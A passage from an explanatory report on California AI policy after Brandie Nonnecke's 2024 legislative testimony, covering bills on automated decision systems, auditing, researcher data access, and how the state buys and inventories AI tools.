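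Her next attempt, AB 1018, originally required developers to evaluate their tools' performance and submit to third-party audits. It would also have let people appeal automated decisions. In September 2025 she delayed the bill for a year to allow talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. When the bill returned in August 2026, it no longer required audits or impact assessments. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) shows that the Orange County business group still objected to the cost of compliance and the risk of lawsuits.

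By then the bill mostly required developers to give instructions to the tool's users, and those users to explain unfavourable decisions and hear appeals. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) lists the last action on 30 August, when the bill was ready for a Senate vote. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that the two-year session ended the next day. Unfinished bills lapse when the session ends.

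Newsom did sign a narrower bill, SB 947 (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). It forbids employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system, and requires a human to corroborate the result when an employer relies mainly on such a system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The law's rules cover discipline and dismissal, so they would not help the women rejected by the hiring tool.

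The privacy agency's regulations are closer to what Nonnecke recommended. Its board, which then included her, adopted the final rules on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses covered by California's privacy law must assess the risks before they use personal information in certain ways, including to automate significant decisions about people. Those already using it in these ways when the rules took effect have until the end of 2027 to complete an assessment, and must send the agency summary information from April 2028.

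The final rules cover less than the draft Soltani described to the committee. The draft included technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, but the final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces one. An employer whose managers genuinely review the tool's rankings may avoid this trigger, even if the rankings influence them. Businesses carry out the assessments themselves and don't need an outside auditor. The agency has a chance to find the omissions Nonnecke worried about only if it demands the full document.

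California finally required independent audits of AI in SB 1119, a companion chatbot law that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, the day after he signed AB 1405. Operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Tobey and colleagues say no other state requires either for companion chatbots. Nonnecke had advised against laws aimed at one type of AI, yet the audits she favoured passed for a form of generative AI and failed for hiring and lending tools. A likely reason is that AB 1018 would have affected employers, lenders and many other businesses, while SB 1119 affects a small number of companies and protects children.

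### Licences in federal proposals

The strongest support for licensing auditors has come from a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. According to the Assembly committee, a federal centre would set the auditors' qualifications and could revoke their licences.

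That month Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggested that government explore licensing evaluators, and proposed public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Pooled funding addresses Nonnecke's worry more directly than a licence does, because a licensed auditor still wants to please the client who pays.

### Researcher data access

Independent researchers offer another outside check, which the company does not pay for. Researcher data access is a right or arrangement that lets them study data held by technology companies. Nonnecke's position on it comes from her writing and organising. She did not raise it in her 2024 testimony, and she was not a witness at a Senate hearing on platform transparency in May 2022.

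In *EU and US legislation seek to open up digital platform data*, published in Science in February 2022, Nonnecke and Camille Carlton argued that platforms had few legal duties to share data and strong business reasons not to. They concluded that researchers were unlikely to get enough data without binding rules that also protected privacy. They discussed the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and thought both could still fall short.

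Nonnecke also founded the Public Interest Research Alliance, a coalition that aims to agree on principles and practical guides for collecting, storing and using platform data, according to a Federation of American Scientists biography. The coalition is non-binding and cannot make a company release anything, but its guides could help address a common objection to giving researchers access, that they might mishandle people's data.

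Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform regulation, supported access laws at the 2022 hearing, but she warned in testimony published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that police might use such laws to get around limits on government surveillance. She also said that rules designed for Google or Facebook could burden much smaller companies, and that forced disclosure might violate the First Amendment. As an easier first step, she suggested changing the laws that restrict "scraping", the automated collection of data from public websites.

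The EU has since gone much further than the United States. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can request public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

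Congress has not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, so American researchers still depend largely on the access companies choose to offer. Companies can withdraw that access, as Meta did in August 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. The European law lets researchers study a social media feed, Nonnecke's first example of AI at the hearing, but gives them no similar right to examine an employer's hiring tool or a bank's lending model.

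## How government should choose and use AI

Josh Lowenthal said at the February 2024 hearing that he heard little discussion of how AI could improve public services. He thought government was reluctant to use new technology, and asked how it could deliver more while taking AI's risks seriously. Nonnecke welcomed the question but criticised the state's main effort so far, Governor Newsom's September 2023 executive order. According to CalMatters, she called it "a little bit short sighted" and compared it to chasing a shiny toy. Generative AI had potential, she said, but simpler kinds of AI could also make the state more efficient, and agencies already used many of them. She wanted agencies to identify a problem before buying a tool to solve it.

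### Newsom's order and the earlier procurement project

Nonnecke said the order called for agencies to identify ways to implement generative AI, but the text of the State of California's *Executive order* only required them to "consider" buying it where it could improve their work, and to consider pilot projects by July 2024. Any pilot had to measure whether the tool improved residents' access to services and whether it helped staff do their jobs.

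Much of the order was about preparation. It set deadlines for a report on benefits and risks, buying guidelines, secure test environments, staff training and new contract terms. Nonnecke's criticism is fairer as a comment on the order's scope. For example, agencies had to list their high-risk uses of generative AI, but that list would leave out an older model that scores prisoners or benefit claims.

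She had some reason to expect a broader approach. Her lab and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had spent two years working with the California Department of Technology and state procurement staff, who choose and buy goods and services for the government, to prepare the state for new AI products. Techwire reported that Pam Haase, the department's chief of statewide technology policy, told vendors the lab was studying possible uses of AI and writing a report with recommendations. The department also planned ethical guidelines and a practical playbook.

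It is unclear how much of the lab's advice the state followed. The buying guidelines came out in March 2024, a month after the hearing. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI General Guidance* (2024) is for procurement staff, technology and security officers, and lawyers. According to StateScoop, departments must assess a generative AI tool's risks and benefits in writing, test it for bias and accuracy, and set up a team to monitor its use. The Department of General Services reviews applications, but each agency decides whether to buy, so the choice is left to the people who best understand the problem but whom vendors are also trying to persuade.

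### The test of appropriateness

Lowenthal then asked how legislators could tell which tool to use in which situation. Nonnecke answered with appropriateness, the first of the University of California's AI principles. Under the *UC Responsible AI Principles*, the university should weigh AI's benefits and risks, and the needs of those affected, before deciding whether it "should be applied or prohibited". Nonnecke had led the writing of the report that set out the principles, the university's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

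Josh Hoover, who had written a resolution endorsing the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, later asked her which founding principles AI developers should follow. Nonnecke named six "common ones" from memory and joked that she had managed six out of seven. The university's list has eight, so she may have been thinking of a different one.

| University of California principle | Nonnecke's answer to Hoover |
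|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes, including what data a system uses |
| Accuracy, reliability and safety | Safety only |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Yes |
| Privacy and security | Yes |
| Human values | No |
| Shared benefit and prosperity | No |
| Accountability | Yes, including a way to challenge harmful decisions |

Leaving out accuracy was awkward because Hoover had just asked whether developers should emphasise accuracy over other values. Neither list includes guidance on what to do when principles conflict. Michael Karanicolas of UCLA had raised this problem at a California Senate hearing six days earlier, giving the example of privacy rules that reduce accuracy and, as a result, possibly fairness.

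### A vendor's pitch

An example with invented figures shows how the appropriateness test could work. A vendor offers a state benefits office a generative AI chatbot to shorten waits on its phone line, which takes 10,000 calls a month. The procurement officer first asks why people are calling. Staff find that 6,000 calls are to check whether a claim has arrived, 2,500 have reached the wrong team, and 1,500 are about a letter the caller doesn't understand.

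A web page showing the status of each claim would help the first group without any AI. A simple model that sorts calls by topic could direct the second group to the right team. Only the third group needs something that can explain a letter in plain language, so the chatbot suits 15% of the calls.

The officer then tests the chatbot on old questions that staff have already answered. If it gets 5% wrong, 75 callers a month could get bad advice about their benefits. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how often staff make them. Rewriting the letter might be cheaper and safer than either.

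Vendors may also add generative AI to a product that an agency is buying for another reason. California's *What to do if you unexpectedly discovered GenAI during procurement* tells staff to pause the purchase and assess the risk. If the risk is moderate or high, they must consult the Department of Technology before continuing.

### The case for trying generative AI early

State officials defended the order at the Senate hearing on 21 February 2024. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Amy Tong, secretary of the Government Operations Agency, said the goal was to "learn by doing". The state had started five pilots, two on traffic and road safety and one each on tax call centres, translating benefits information and inspecting healthcare facilities.

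The buying process partly addressed Nonnecke's objection. The state published a description of each problem, invited vendors to propose solutions, and planned to test the best ideas for up to six months before deciding on a full contract. But it had already decided that the solutions would use generative AI, so the process could not show whether something simpler would work better.

An agency that waits for the perfect tool also leaves people with bad service. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho testified at the same hearing that outdated technology was already hurting people. When the pandemic hit, unemployment systems in 12 states, including California, still relied on a programming language from 1959. The share of benefits processed on time fell from 97% to just above 50%.

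Ho also advised training procurement officials to ask vendors the right questions and continuing to check AI systems after agencies buy them. A model trained on one group of hospital patients, for instance, may become less accurate as the patients change. Ho described a federal fellow with engineering experience who told a vendor that its claims sounded like public relations and asked to speak to its engineers. Agencies need people who can question vendors this way to apply Nonnecke's test of appropriateness.

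Ho and Nonnecke disagreed less about which tools to use. Ho's main success story was a "simple system" that matched bilingual contact tracers with Covid patients in Santa Clara County and improved same-day tracing by 12%. Even Addie Cooke of Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, said open-ended chatbots were often unsuitable for the public sector. Cooke preferred tools like New York's Perkins, which answers questions about unemployment claims but makes no decisions about them. New York launched Perkins in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

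Pilots are a reasonable way to settle the argument if agencies are willing to end the bad ones. Karanicolas warned the senators that people who have invested heavily in a project may not let it fail. At least two of the five pilots led to contracts. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced that the transport department would use generative AI to reduce traffic delays and study near misses involving cyclists and pedestrians.

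Bauer-Kahan responded to Nonnecke's criticism of the order by saying that her committee was planning a joint oversight hearing with the budget committee on what the state was asking vendors for and how it would protect privacy. It is unclear whether the hearing took place.

### Residents' data

Bauer-Kahan also asked how to protect Californians' data in the pilots. Nonnecke suggested that agencies use only the data they need, and ask whether they need personal information at all. She also suggested they make sure that an outside company such as OpenAI holds the data securely and does not use it to train its wider model. Personal information is difficult to remove once a model has been trained on it.

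The state's technology director, Liana Bailey-Crimmins, had already told the Senate that the five pilots would use only public data, in a test environment isolated from other state systems. This is a sensible way to test a translation tool, but a tool that answers questions about someone's benefits eventually needs their records. The contract with the vendor then has to protect those records. Cooke said Google did not train its models on cloud customers' data without permission. Ho warned that some vendors tried to claim government data as their own and sell it back.

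Even a good contract protects only the data handled under it. An employee who pastes a case file into a free chatbot bypasses that protection. Cooke urged the state to teach staff the difference between consumer products and those built for organisations.

Newsom's second order on generative AI, *Executive Order N-5-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), gave officials until late July 2026 to publish a toolkit on collecting less data, with templates and contract terms. The requirement closely matches Nonnecke's first suggestion, but data minimisation is a standard privacy principle, so the idea may not have come from her testimony.

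### Education

Al Muratsuchi's question about students and ChatGPT was harder to answer with a procurement test, because students can use a chatbot whether or not their university buys one. Nonnecke said the University of California was "grappling" with it. She said students would need these tools at work, but they also had to learn to write an essay and make a logical argument. The university let each of its ten campuses decide how to apply the AI principles. This flexibility suits different courses, but Nonnecke did not describe a rule that teachers could apply when they suspect a student used a chatbot to write an essay. The University of California AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide* does not provide one either. It covers AI for administrative work and excludes teaching and research.

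Nonnecke gave no view of her own on AI's effect on teaching jobs, though Muratsuchi raised the subject twice. Legislators were already working on AI in education, according to the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *California at the Forefront* (2024). Muratsuchi had introduced a bill to set up a working group on AI in schools, and another member's bill would have stopped community colleges from replacing teaching staff with AI.

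### The search for older systems

A state inventory soon tested Nonnecke's claim that simpler AI was already in use across the state. AB 302, a 2023 law, required the Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" in state agencies. The definition covers systems, from old statistical models to generative AI, that assist or replace human decisions with serious effects in areas such as jobs, healthcare and criminal justice.

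The first list was empty because none of the 198 agencies that replied, out of 204, reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). This was hard to believe because, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, legislative staff had estimated that monitoring such systems would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

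The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), they included COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica had investigated in Florida. California prisons had used it for at least a decade. Others checked unemployment claims for fraud, supervised remote exams and tried to detect students' use of generative AI. The department said it found more systems this time because it met with agencies and questioned them about their answers.

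The second inventory strongly supports Nonnecke because it shows that agencies had been using consequential older systems for years and that the state's first attempt to find them failed. It also shows that a detector bought to address Muratsuchi's worry about essays can be a high-risk system, since a false positive could lead a university to punish an honest student. The University of California is exempt from the inventory, so any detectors on its campuses would not appear there.

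Legislators have done more to count these systems than to control them. SB 896, a 2024 bill by Senator Bill Dodd, originally required agencies to evaluate the risks of automated decision systems before adopting them. Newsom signed it that September as the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. Under the law, agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services must say so and explain how to reach a human employee. SB 1248, which would have stopped agencies from denying someone a service solely because of an automated system's output, died in the appropriations process in 2026.

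### Generative AI for the whole workforce

California has since moved well beyond pilots. The California Governor's Office (2026) announced in June that state agencies and local governments could buy Anthropic's Claude at half price, with free training. The state has built its own assistant, Poppy, which helps employees draft documents and research policy. It planned to start rolling Poppy out statewide in July, after 67 departments had contributed to the pilot.

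These purchases are hard to judge by Nonnecke's test, because a general assistant isn't designed for a single problem. Employees may find good uses for it that no procurement officer would have predicted. But the same assistant can summarise a public report or help decide whether someone receives benefits, so an agency that approves the tool still needs to check the riskier uses separately.

Newsom's 2026 order also asked officials to recommend ways for vendors to explain their safeguards against harmful bias and civil rights violations. Hake (2026), in *California's AI Transparency Stack*, argues that California buys enough technology for its contract terms to spread to private customers. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, analysed thousands of state and local AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that they overwhelmingly lacked terms on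 transparency, fairness and accountability.

In a June 2025 interview with Publishers Weekly about libraries, Nonnecke gave similar advice on purchasing power. She suggested that small libraries join together, as the University of California's ten campuses had done to set conditions, and refuse to buy from vendors that are not transparent. Her main test was still whether librarians really need AI or just need to fix a "clunky and outdated" process.

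She was more forthcoming about jobs than she had been with Muratsuchi. AI would not necessarily replace workers, she said, but workers who could use it well would replace those who could not. She hoped librarians could hand some tasks to AI and spend more time with the public, but a library short of money could cut staff instead.
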